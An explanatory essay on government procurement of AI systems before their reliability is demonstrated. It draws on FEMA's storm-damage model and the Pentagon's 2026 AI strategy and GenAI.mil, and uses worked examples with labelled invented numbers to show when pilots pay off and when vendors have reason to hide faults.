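# Government procurement of AI systems before their reliability is demonstrated

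## What does it mean to buy an AI system before its reliability is demonstrated?

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private companies for tasks such as running office chatbots, comparing travelers' faces with photographs and marking possible military targets in overhead imagery. They often commit to a system before its reliability is demonstrated. A commitment is anything that makes it hard for the buyer to withdraw, such as a signed order, an announced deployment date, a budget line or dependence on the system. Reliability is demonstrated when tests that the seller does not control, run in conditions like those of use, show that the system fails no more often than a stated rate.

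Any buyer of something new commits to some extent before knowing how it will perform, and sometimes nobody would build it without that commitment. The difficulty is that a vendor may have quite different incentives to look for faults and report them once the customer can no longer leave.

US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. One of the 13 purchases GAO examined closely went through every stage, from identifying a need to retiring the system. It was a model that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), used to judge storm damage to buildings from aerial photographs.

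### From need to renewal

A purchase normally starts with a need. After a hurricane, FEMA has to work out which buildings were damaged and how badly, over an area too large for inspectors to walk. FEMA's *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs*, a public description of the damage data, states the goal as understanding the full extent of the impact within 72 hours. In GovCIO Media & Research's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA’s Disaster Response*, FEMA officials describe using aerial imagery to decide where to send search and rescue teams and where to open registration centers for survivors.

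In the solicitation, the agency writes down its requirements and invites companies to make offers. This is a good time to state an acceptable failure rate, because vendors can still factor it into their prices. In the award stage that follows, officials compare offers, negotiate and sign the contract. Anything the contract omits is hard to obtain later. For example, GAO reports that FEMA staff could not share a model's outputs with other federal agencies and the states because they had not secured certain data rights at the award. The officials regretted this because they thought sharing the outputs would have helped disaster recovery. Sharing them would presumably also have given FEMA an easy way to check the model, since state officials know the local area.

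After the vendor delivers, the agency decides on acceptance, its formal agreement that the delivery meets the contract. Under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the main federal purchasing rulebook, an authorized official either takes ownership of supplies or approves services as performance of the contract. Officials may also accept something incomplete or defective on condition that the contractor corrects it by a set date. For commercial services, broadly those that a company also sells to the public, the government must rely on the contractor to do all the testing needed before delivery. No contract may bar the government from making its own inspection, but the rules apparently allow an agency to accept an AI service based only on the seller's test results.

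FEMA deployed the model in 2022 and used it that year after Hurricane Ian. Staff found that it struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions not in its training data. They gave the vendor suggestions for improving accuracy but told GAO that they did not document them. FEMA then chose to keep using the vendor for disaster relief for another 12 months.

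The missing record matters most at renewal. Many contracts include an option, which is the buyer's right to order more at a price agreed in advance. Before using one, a federal contracting officer must consider, among other things, whether the contractor's performance has been acceptable. If staff tell the vendor about a fault but never write it down, it will not be in the officer's file, and colleagues elsewhere who order under the same contract will not see it. On the second problem, GAO notes that FEMA personnel across the country might use the system without knowing what the first users had learned.

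In February 2026 DHS officials told GAO's auditors that the effort had ended and that FEMA no longer used it. GAO gives no reason, so the retirement isn't evidence about how serious the dwelling problem was. The customer's own staff found that problem and told the vendor, so the vendor wasn't hiding it. The case shows a buyer extending its commitment to a system when only a few of its people knew about the system's failures.

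### Capability and reliability

A system is capable if it can do a task at all, and reliable if it does the task at a known failure rate in the conditions of use. There is good evidence that FEMA's model was capable, but very little about how reliable it was.

DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), an archived list of the department's AI systems, gives the best account of how the model was used. The model was trained on historical photographs of disaster damage and classified structures in new aerial images as damaged or undamaged. After Hurricane Ian, it reduced the number of structures needing human review from over a million to 77,000 and shortened the job from weeks to days. Human analysts then checked the structures it had classified as destroyed or as having minor or major damage.

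The model saved an impressive amount of labor, and the human check was a real safeguard, but only against false reports of damage. An analyst could correct the model when it marked an intact building "destroyed", but nobody rechecked the more than 920,000 structures it passed as undamaged. If the model was wrong about one in a hundred of those, it missed over 9,000 damaged buildings. DHS does not say how many it actually missed, and the labor saving would be the same whatever the number.

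The OECD's *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*, an entry in an international catalogue of AI tools, repeats the Hurricane Ian figures and says the tool is more precise. It gives no error rate, and the OECD states that it does not vet the entries. Although this page also looks official, it adds no independent evidence for the original claim, which is about workload.

*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes a model that assesses building damage from images taken by small drones. The drones can collect up to 369 gigabytes in a day, more than experts at the scene can interpret. During the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene, the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. This shows that software can do such work at useful speed, but a buyer would still want to know how many of the 415 assessments were wrong, and whether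 they overstated or understated the damage.

A failure rate also means little unless the buyer knows the conditions under which it was measured. A rate measured on Florida suburbs after a hurricane would be weak evidence about farmhouses after a tornado, and FEMA's staff expected this kind of problem. An average can also hide differences between types of building. In an invented example, a model that is right about 95 percent of all buildings might be right about 98 percent of detached houses and only 70 percent of mobile homes, if mobile homes are a small enough share of the total. An agency that relied on the average to decide where to send help would then serve people in mobile homes worst.

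### Two kinds of test

A specification test checks whether a system meets the requirements in its contract, usually under controlled conditions. An operational test checks whether the system does the job the agency bought it for when ordinary users work with it in realistic conditions.

Suppose a contract requires a model to assign the correct damage class to 90 percent of the buildings in an archive of storm photographs. If the vendor runs the model on the archive and it classifies 92 percent correctly, it has passed a specification test. In an operational test, the agency's own analysts would use the model during the first 72 hours after a real or closely simulated storm, with cloud over part of the area and some of the imagery late. Evaluators would compare the results with what inspectors found on the ground and count the wrecked homes the analysts missed because the model's output led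 them to look elsewhere.

Realistic conditions can include a very wide range of inputs. The NAPSG Foundation (2026), a nonprofit for mapping in public safety, published answers that FEMA staff gave on a hurricane-season call in June 2026. Staff said they can assess imagery from partners' drones and even footage that a member of the public posts on YouTube, which few contracts would list as a test input.

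A model can pass the first test and fail the second even if no one cheated. If the contract did not mention types of dwelling, a model that confuses them still conforms to it. Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul* grades defects by their consequences. A critical defect is likely to create a hazard or prevent a vital agency mission, while a minor one has little effect on use. But these grades apply only to nonconformance, meaning a failure to meet the contract's requirements. An agency that discovers a serious weakness outside those requirements may have to negotiate, and perhaps pay, for the repair.

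A system can also miss a badly chosen requirement and still serve its users well. A specification test is only as informative as the specification, and the people writing a specification for a new kind of AI system often do not yet know which failures will matter.

### The scale of commitment

Commitment comes in degrees. The table sets out a typical order, though a purchase can skip steps.

| Step | What the buyer has taken on | What it costs to leave |
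|---|---|---|
| Free trial | Staff time, and perhaps some data in the vendor's hands | Almost nothing |
| Paid pilot | A modest sum for a limited period | The price of the pilot, plus some embarrassment if officials have announced it |
| Prototype agreement | A share of development costs, under a US "other transaction agreement" outside the standard contracting rules | The money already spent and the delay of starting again with another vendor |
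| Option | A right to buy more, with no duty to do so | No fee if the option lapses, but the agency needs a replacement by then |
| Production order | A duty to pay for a quantity or a term | Payment for work done and the vendor's costs of stopping, plus wasted training and installation |
| Dependence | Procedures, data and staffing that assume the system works | Rebuilding the old way of working, or running two systems at once |

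The legal barriers to leaving a contract are often lower than outsiders expect. US federal contracts generally let the government stop for its own convenience if it pays for the work done and reasonable closing costs. The practical barriers tend to be higher, and they can grow without any new agreement, as staff forget the old method or a budget office stops funding it.

Dropping an AI system early can cost an agency little. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for finding signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers before it entered production. According to GAO, the gain over existing tools did not justify the extra cost.

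Official labels are a poor guide to how much an agency relies on an AI system, because the agency may already depend on a system it calls a pilot. Federal policy exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose outputs weigh heavily in decisions about people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license-plate tool back to "pilot" without explanation, although the Department of Homeland Security gave September 2025 as the date it became operational. It also reports that a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water had been operational since September 2024, although the department's previous inventory called it a pilot.

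Lock-in is at the far end of the scale. A buyer is locked in when changing vendors would cost more than tolerating the current vendor's faults. The buyer can get a quotation for a replacement, but without a measured failure rate it has no comparable figure for the harm those faults cause, and unmeasured harm is easy to treat as zero.

FEMA seems to have avoided lock-in. It could stop using the AI because it had kept analysts who knew the work, and its damage assessments continued after the AI effort ended. In June 2026 answers published by the NAPSG Foundation, staff still offered an assessment whenever a region, state or locality asked for one. But unless FEMA has another tool, human reviewers would again have to assess over a million structures after a storm on the scale of Ian, with the same 72-hour goal.

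### What is different about AI

Conventional software can be unreliable too, and agencies have long bought it before anyone had tested it properly. But a programmer writes the rules of a conventional program, so a reviewer can in principle read them and find the line that produces a wrong result. The FEMA model instead relies on statistical patterns it formed from old photographs, with no written rule for telling a damaged mobile home from a damaged house. The practical way to discover that those patterns confuse the two is to compare many outputs with the truth. For such systems, testing has to catch many of the errors that design review could catch in conventional software.

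Commercial developers update their models continually, so a test result for one version is only indirect evidence about the next. FEMA's model was also meant to improve over time through a feedback loop that used analysts' corrections. That is a sensible feature, but it means that an error rate from the autumn of 2022, had anyone published one, would have needed updating.

An AI system's accuracy can fall even when nobody changes the model. Machine-learning systems do best on data like their training data, so they may do worse on images from a different region or a new camera, or on a building style absent from the old photographs. GAO calls a decline in reliability over time "model drift." A conventional payroll program may also fail when the tax rules change, but the agency knows the date of the change. Drift has no known date, so an agency needs to keep testing after acceptance, under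 contract terms that allow it. Officials behind another FEMA tool, which drafted disaster plans for local governments, used an existing contract to save time and then found that they could not require the vendor to test after the award.

### Product or service

An agency can buy AI as a product or as a service. A product is software that the agency can keep at one version, test and continue using. With a service, the agency pays the vendor to run the system and supply its outputs until the contract ends. Most of the contracts that GAO reviewed in depth were for services, which GAO often considers the better approach because AI needs continuing assessment. Officials overseeing some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm.

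There is a good case for buying an AI system as a service. The vendor can repair a fault for every customer at once, while a product that an agency holds at one version keeps its faults and gradually becomes outdated. But an agency that buys a service gives up some control over evidence of the system's reliability. The vendor can replace the model from one month to the next, and unless the contract requires notice, the agency may learn of the change from its effects. The vendor also holds the logs and sees failures across all its customers, so the agency depends more on the vendor's willingness to report them.

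Buying a service rather than a product also changes how officials accept the system. They accept a product in a single decision about an identifiable thing, but they approve a service repeatedly as the vendor performs the work. This in principle gives them many chances to object, though each approval may be routine, particularly if nobody has recorded what went wrong the month before.

A purchase can also combine the two forms, which affects the cost of leaving. The Army received proposals for targeting software on a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which GAO puts at more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The vehicle would have been a product and the software a subscription, so the Army could have owned the vehicle outright and still had to pay every year to keep the targeting software. Army officials rejected the proposals.

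## Why do governments buy early, and when does it make sense?

An agency that waits for demonstrated reliability also takes a risk. It keeps using its old method, which may be slow or inaccurate, and the new system may be out of date before anyone finishes testing it. People who want governments to buy AI early are mostly worried about what agencies lose by waiting, and there is good evidence that these losses can be large.

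### The cost of being late

AI companies release new models every few months, but federal buying is much slower. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the standard rules can take two years to award, partly because approval can take up to a year. They said that agencies buying at that pace are no longer buying innovation. An agency that chose a chatbot at the start of such a process and could not switch would start out with a model several generations old.

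Major weapons take even longer. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the expected wait for a first usable capability at more than 12 years. Each month of delay leaves troops with older equipment, which the military must also pay to maintain.

Defense officials also worry about rivals, which for the United States mainly means China. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes Chinese competitions and procurement pipelines that repeatedly turn civilian AI into military capability. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, Georgetown University researchers analyzed thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests and found that it was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets. These requests are weak evidence that China is ahead, because they show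 what its military wants but reveal little about what works. But a defense ministry can't wait for proof that a rival's system works before pursuing its own.

India put Akashteer, an AI air-defense network, into service in 2024 before it had fully settled the procedures for using it. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* credits the decision with a short-term advantage but notes that military doctrine lagged behind the equipment.

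Another argument for buying early is that a small purchase may be the best test available. Some faults appear only when ordinary users try a system, as FEMA's staff found when the agency's damage model confused types of dwelling. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet, so an agency that insists on one could wait a long time.

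*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) gives an example of learning through use. In a program to modernize US military command centers, operators worked directly with technologists, reached a minimum usable version in 18 months and deployed it globally six months later. The account is not neutral, because Plumb used to run the office that led the program, and it includes no failure rates. Still, two years to global deployment is impressive compared with 12 years.

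I think these arguments are strong, but they don't all support early commitment.

The two years at Veterans Affairs are spent largely on market research and approvals, and an agency could run a trial during that time without adding any delay. For weapons, Oakley (2025), in *Defense Acquisition Reform*, GAO's testimony to Congress, blames a process that fixes cost, schedule and performance before anyone has tested the critical technologies. On this account, early commitment is part of the reason the Defense Department delivers late. Testing does cause some delay, and Oakley lists it with design and technical problems among the reasons six programs slipped by about a year or more, but the delay is justified when a test finds a real fault.

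One argument for buying early is that nobody would build a new product without a promised purchase. This applies less to general-purpose AI, since companies invested over $250 billion in AI in 2024 and would have built chatbots without a federal order. The developer of targeting software for one army's combat vehicle can more reasonably ask for a commitment, because the software has only one customer.

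### Money that may be lost

Officials sometimes buy early to protect their funding, whatever the merits of the product. Defense budgeting requires long-range funding commitments before officials fully understand whether a program's technology, design, money and schedule fit together. GAO finds that this gives them a reason to award huge development contracts quickly, before the budget is "lost" to another program. A manager who holds back $50 million until a trial ends may lose it to a colleague who has already signed a contract.

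Budget pressure makes signing early sensible for the manager, but it doesn't justify early commitment for the government as a whole, which gains nothing because the money would have paid for something else.

GAO contrasts this with how leading companies develop products. These companies review the case for each product at least every six months, asking whether customers still need it, what it should include, what it is worth to the company and when it can be ready. If the answers are bad, they stop or change course. They hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design for a minimum viable product, the simplest version that customers would find valuable. They validate the design by building physical or digital prototypes that combine all the hardware and software, and testing them in the product's operating environment.

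A government can't copy this exactly, because an agency usually receives money from a legislature for a stated purpose and period, while a company can move money between products whenever it likes. As of June 2026, nearly all of GAO's recommendations for writing these practices into defense policy had still not been implemented.

Some AI programs have staged their spending anyway. The Defense Department first funded Maven, which uses AI to analyze imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They also described giving several vendors relatively small contracts and testing their systems before committing to larger purchases. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, is also testing the reliability of several companies' models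 before it awards multi-year contracts for its chatbot platform, USAi.

### The January 2026 strategy

On November 7, 2025, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since late 2025), announced an overhaul of the department's purchasing. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Overhaul of DOD Acquisition Systems* quotes his speech: "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle." He added that the department would have failed if troops died or the country lost because equipment came too late. One memorandum set out a faster "Warfighting Acquisition System" that gives buyers more flexibility, and another abolished the existing process for setting weapon requirements. In June 2026, GAO said it was too soon to see tangible results.

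Hegseth applied the same thinking to AI in a memorandum of January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. It describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future and requires officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system behaves as its developers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the word, and managers also use it to mean agreement among offices, so the sentence may be less about AI safety than it seems.

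Hegseth ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The office must measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. Hegseth does not ask for a failure rate, though the office could count failures under mission impact.

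The passage on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth calls for eliminating "blockers to" a list of things that includes test and evaluation, certification and authorizations to operate, which are formal approvals to run a system on a government network. Read literally, this could mean removing whatever slows the tests down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," which implies that testing is one of the policies slowing things down. Hegseth's speech three days later doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez quotes him as saying that barriers to testing and authorization "are now treated as operational risks."

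Jessica Tillipman, a professor of government procurement law at George Washington University, is more critical. In Kirkland (2026), *Professor: Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy Will 'Pressure' Contractors to Move Fast*, she calls 30 days an extraordinary pace for a department that spent years building ways to test systems throughout their lives. She points out that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls when the board waives a requirement. Such a control might be closer monitoring in the first months of use to make up for a shorter test beforehand.

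Tillipman also objects to Hegseth's wish for every AI services contract to permit "any lawful use." Tillipman expects negotiations to start from that term, leaving officials to justify adding oversight such as audit rights or testing duties. In March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused similar language allowing "all lawful purposes" (Rosen 2026, *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*). A vendor's limits on use can reflect its ethics, but a buyer can also learn from them where the vendor doubts its own product.

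The department has several possible replies. The board can't waive statutes, and Congress has added some relevant ones. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes provisions of the defense act for fiscal 2026 that require the department to develop standards and frameworks for AI and to set up a senior committee to form policy on evaluating it. The U.S. Army's *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops* maintains that the November reform "does not call for cutting corners." Hegseth also orders program managers to buy systems with open interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help, which would make it cheaper to leave a bad vendor.

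The department's best reply is probably that field use is a test. Hegseth wants operators to try systems and give feedback "within days not years," and laboratory tests lack ordinary users working in real conditions. Field testing works only if users can recognize failures and somebody records them. A wrong summary of a long document looks much like a right one, and heavy use would make the tool look successful whether or not its summaries were accurate. The department also has fewer independent testers to help, because Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in 2025, according to War on the Rocks.

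Authorization has remained slower than the strategy demands. Hegseth said in January that Grok, xAI's model, would join the department's AI platform that month, but it arrived on August 31 together with ChatGPT, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes months of the wait for ChatGPT to security testing. So the department kept some checks, but security testing shows whether a system is safe to connect and doesn't measure how often its answers are wrong.

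### GenAI.mil

That platform, GenAI.mil, is the department's largest experiment in early adoption. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 in December (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

Later figures suggest that daily use was lower. In September another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) also quotes Mazol describing the 80,000 as people who used generative AI, on the department's own earlier models, when the administration took office. The comparison with that figure therefore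 mixes different tools and probably different measures of use. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a still higher figure. The numbers are hard to reconcile, but all of them show very fast growth.

Usage figures don't show how well the platform works. In a message that Joint Base San Antonio published, Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and make AI part of their daily work, so some people use it because they were told to. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed no error rates or accuracy measures. Michael's main evidence of the platform's value is time saved, such as staff loading papers into it and drafting a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200.

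Early adoption is easier to defend here than for a weapon. Most of the work is administrative, and a person can correct a bad job description before anyone relies on it. The tool displays a reminder to check its output. If checking a report against its sources took 50 hours, the department would still save 145 hours. But users have built more than 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks with less supervision. Mazol also says the department will extend the leading models to its secret and top-secret networks. Good results with job descriptions would be poor evidence that AI is reliable enough for those uses.

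### What a pilot is worth

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a system costs $200 million and has an even chance of working. It is worth $400 million to the agency if it works and nothing if it fails. The odds and the value are invented, but the price is realistic. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The New Iron Triangle* puts the Defense Department's contracts with leading AI developers at nearly $200 million each.

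Suppose an agency that buys now has an even chance of gaining or losing $200 million, so its average gain is zero. It could instead spend $10 million on a pilot that passes 90 percent of good systems and 20 percent of bad ones, and buy only if the system passes. Testers call the 20 percent chance of passing a bad system the consumer's risk and the 10 percent chance of failing a good one the producer's risk.

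| Outcome | Probability | Gain or loss, before the pilot's cost |
|---|---|---|
| System works and passes | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | +$200 million |
| System works but does not pass | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 |
| System fails in use but passes the pilot | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | −$200 million |
| System would fail and does not pass | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0 |

The average is 0.45 × $200 million minus 0.10 × $200 million, or $70 million, which leaves $60 million after the agency pays for the pilot. Nearly all the improvement comes from the last row, the 40 percent of cases in which the pilot stops the agency from buying a system that doesn't work.

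Delay reduces this advantage. If waiting removes a fraction *d* of the benefit, a working system is worth $400 million × (1 − *d*). The pilot's expected net value then falls to $60 million − $180 million × *d*, which reaches zero when *d* is one third. The pilot beats buying at once when *d* is below one third.

The longer a system stays useful, the longer a pilot can run before it loses a third of the benefit. If the benefits arrive evenly over a fixed 18 months, a six-month pilot loses that third, which is the whole margin. If they arrive over 20 years, a one-year pilot loses only 5 percent of them, and the agency still nets $51 million. The fast aging of AI models is therefore an argument against long pilots. The argument is weaker when the agency can buy the newest version after the pilot, because the useful period then starts later as well. But the agency then has to judge how far the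 results for the old version apply to the new one.

The pilot doesn't need to be very good. With the other numbers unchanged and no delay, running it is better than buying at once unless it passes more than 80 percent of failing systems. A pilot that passes 90 percent of both working and failing systems is useless, and the agency loses its $10 million. This could happen if the vendor chose the test cases.

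In his sentence about speed and alignment, Hegseth in effect claims that, for military AI in general, delay causes larger losses than a check would prevent. That may be true of some systems, but it seems better to do the calculation separately for each one, because its inputs differ enormously between a chatbot and a weapon.

### When buying early makes sense

Changing the numbers shows which conditions favor an early purchase. The most obvious is an urgent need. A model that maps storm damage is most useful in the first days after a hurricane, so an agency without one might sensibly try an unproven model that week, provided it kept its inspectors. But the particular task has to be urgent. Hegseth asks officials to approach risk "as if we were at war," which would make every purchase urgent, including routine ones such as software for writing job descriptions.

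The ability to leave easily matters as much. Suppose the agency can spot a failed system in use and leave after losing only $50 million of the $200 million. Buying at once then nets $75 million on average, the same as running the pilot first. If the agency would lose less than $50 million, buying at once is better. A short subscription with an option to renew can limit the loss in much the same way. But the agency has to notice the failure, and one that measures nothing may keep paying for years. FPRI describes the American approach as a bet on faster learning and "faster replacement of what does not work," which also depends on noticing failures.

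Low stakes also favor buying early. The example so far assumes that a failing system wastes only its purchase price. If it also does $100 million of harm whenever the agency puts it into service, buying at once loses $50 million on average, while running a pilot first still gains $50 million. At $600 million of harm, the average gain from the pilot falls to zero, because it passes one bad system in five, which is too many when each does that much harm.

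Human checking can reduce that harm if the checkers see the errors that matter and have time to correct them. FEMA's analysts rechecked only the buildings marked as damaged, so they could not have caught a damaged home that the system missed. The Navy's 2026 AI strategy, which repeats Hegseth's judgment about speed, calls for language models and agents on warships that must work even when an enemy jams communications. A crew whose communications are jammed can't ask the vendor for a repair and may have only minutes to check an answer.

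An agency may also have good reason to expect success before it runs any pilot. In the example, buying at once is the better choice when the chance that the system works exceeds about 83 percent, even if waiting costs nothing. Another agency's measured results on similar work could justify that much confidence, but a vendor's demonstration usually could not, because the vendor chooses what to show.

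## How does a promised purchase affect a vendor's reasons to report faults?

A vendor that chooses what to show a buyer may know of a fault it would rather leave out. Suppose a company is about to win a large order for software that maps storm damage, and its engineers notice that the software often misses wrecked mobile homes. The company can tell the agency and repair the fault, or it can stay quiet and hope to sign the contract before anyone else notices.

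Simple arithmetic suggests that vendors are most tempted to stay quiet about faults when a large purchase is close but the buyer can still back out. A firm guarantee to buy can remove that temptation, so the usual worry that early commitment encourages silence is only partly right.

### The choice before a large award

The vendor's choice depends on eight quantities. The values here are invented.

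| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | What the award is worth to the vendor | $100 million |
| *c* | Cost of repairing the fault | $5 million |
| *r* | Chance that the buyer leaves if the vendor reports the fault | 0.3 |
| *s* | Chance that the buyer leaves if it finds the fault itself | 0.6 |
| *d* | Chance that the buyer finds a hidden fault before the award | 0.2 |
| *P* | Penalty if the buyer finds it then | $10 million |
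| *e* | Chance that a fault still hidden at the award leads to liability later | 0.3 |
| *L* | Size of that liability | $20 million |

The chance *s* is higher than *r* because a buyer that catches a vendor hiding a fault has two reasons to leave, the fault and the concealment.

A vendor that reports the fault pays for the repair and keeps the award unless the buyer leaves. In millions of dollars, it can expect:

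(1 − *r*)*V* − *c* = 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65

If the vendor hides the fault and nobody finds it, the vendor gets the award but may owe damages later, which leaves 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 94 on average. If the buyer does find it, the vendor pays for the repair and the penalty and has a 40 percent chance of keeping the award, which leaves 40 − 5 − 10 = 25. Together, hiding is worth:

(1 − *d*)(*V* − *eL*) + *d*[(1 − *s*)*V* − *c* − *P*] = 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 25 = 80.2

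Hiding wins by $15.2 million. It stops paying only when the buyer's chance of finding the fault passes about 42 percent.

The reason is easier to see after some rearranging. Reporting is the better choice when

(*ds* − *r*)*V* + (1 − *d*)(*eL* − *c*) + *dP* > 0

The first term, the risk to the sale, is −18, while the liability and penalty terms add only 0.8 and 2. A vendor that reports the fault loses the sale 30 percent of the time, while one that hides it loses the sale only 12 percent of the time, because the buyer must first find the fault and then decide to leave. On a $100 million award, that difference far outweighs the other two terms. If only the penalty changed, *P* would have to be about $86 million, nearly as much as the award, to offset the risk to the sale.

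For the same reason, the size of the award matters. With these odds, reporting a fault pays if the award is worth less than about $15.6 million to the vendor. Small first contracts therefore seem to encourage reporting, but only if no larger order depends on them. A company running a $10 million pilot that could lead to a $100 million order will consider the larger sum when deciding what to tell the customer.

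### When the buyer can't leave

Now suppose the government guarantees the purchase, so that *r* and *s* are both zero. Reporting the fault is worth $95 million to the vendor, and hiding it is worth $92.2 million. The vendor has no sale to protect, so hiding the fault saves it only the cost of the repair, which is less than the liability it can expect later.

| Buyer's position | Reporting | Hiding |
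|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 65 | 80.2 |
| Half as likely to leave (*r* = 0.15, *s* = 0.3) | 80 | 86.2 |
| Purchase guaranteed | 95 | 92.2 |
| Guaranteed, but the repair costs $10 million | 90 | 91.2 |
| Guaranteed, with no later liability | 95 | 97 |

The last two rows show that the result holds only under limited conditions. A guarantee removes the vendor's fear of losing the sale but not its wish to avoid an expensive repair. With the other values unchanged, the vendor goes back to hiding the fault once the repair costs more than $8.5 million. It also hides a fault that is cheap to repair if it expects no liability. That could happen if the contract never mentioned mobile homes, since the fault would then not breach it.

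A partial commitment also does little to encourage reporting. If a commitment reduces *r* and *s* in the same proportion, both have to fall to about 16 percent of their original values before reporting becomes the vendor's better choice. Most government commitments are probably far less firm than that, because agencies can usually end a contract by paying the termination costs. Candor may be least likely when a prototype agreement has been signed but a much larger order is still to come, because officials feel committed while the vendor could still lose almost all of the expected business.

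A locked-in agency may also pay to have the fault repaired. If it would pay $8 million for a repair that costs the vendor $5 million, the vendor then makes $3 million by reporting the fault. But a vendor that expects this payment before the award does best by hiding the fault, signing the contract and then reporting the fault as a new discovery. It can expect 0.8 × 103 + 0.2 × 25 = $87.4 million, assuming nobody can prove what it knew earlier. The agency eventually learns about the mobile homes, but too late to refuse the software, and it also pays for the repair.

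### Reputation, rivals and honesty

The calculation measures only the financial pressure on engineers and companies. Some engineers would report a dangerous fault regardless of the financial consequences, and some companies would support them.

It also leaves out reputation. In Klein and Leffler's model, as summarized in Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), sellers keep quality high because they expect profitable sales later. Lost future business can be counted as part of the penalty *P*. Reporting is then in a vendor's financial interest if being caught hiding a fault would cost it about $86 million in fines and lost sales combined. A company that sells to dozens of agencies might well lose that much, but a start-up with one customer probably has less to lose.

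The evidence on reputation is mixed. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, describes market experiments in which sellers offered only poor goods when doing so could not damage their reputations. But the desire for repeat business was not enough to make sellers build a reputation for good quality, while a requirement for truthful advertising or labeling was. Experimental markets differ greatly from government contracting, so these results are only suggestive. Concern for reputation can also discourage reporting, because other customers may hear about a fault that the vendor admits.

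Competition also has opposing effects on a vendor's reasons to report faults. A rival gives the buyer an alternative, which raises *r* and *s*, but it also has a good reason to look for faults in a competitor's product, which raises *d*. If *r* rises to 0.5 and *s* to 0.9, reporting is the vendor's better option only when *d* reaches about 0.5. Rivals would have to find many faults to offset the vendor's added fear of losing the buyer.

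### What a buyer should make of silence

So far the buyer has taken the vendor's silence at face value. Two papers from 1981 argue that a sensible buyer wouldn't.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, can't lie and can label the box for free. If the box has no label, the buyer should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. If the label says "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Any seller with apples therefore does best to give the true number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again, so it doesn't depend on reputation.

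Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any withheld data is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

On this reasoning, an agency that receives accuracy figures for detached houses but not for mobile homes should assume that accuracy for mobile homes is very poor. If every agency did so, a vendor would gain nothing by hiding the figure.

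The argument needs conditions that many purchases of AI don't meet. One is that the buyer knows the seller has the information. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that a firm may be silent because it disliked a test result or because it never ran the test. A buyer who can't tell which will only partly lower its estimate of the product's quality. An AI vendor can often plausibly say that it never measured performance on mobile homes.

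The buyer also has to know what to ask. Grossman concedes that a house can have so many possible defects that its buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask," and the problem is worse with a chatbot that accepts almost any question. Grossman adds that the result fails when disclosure is costly.

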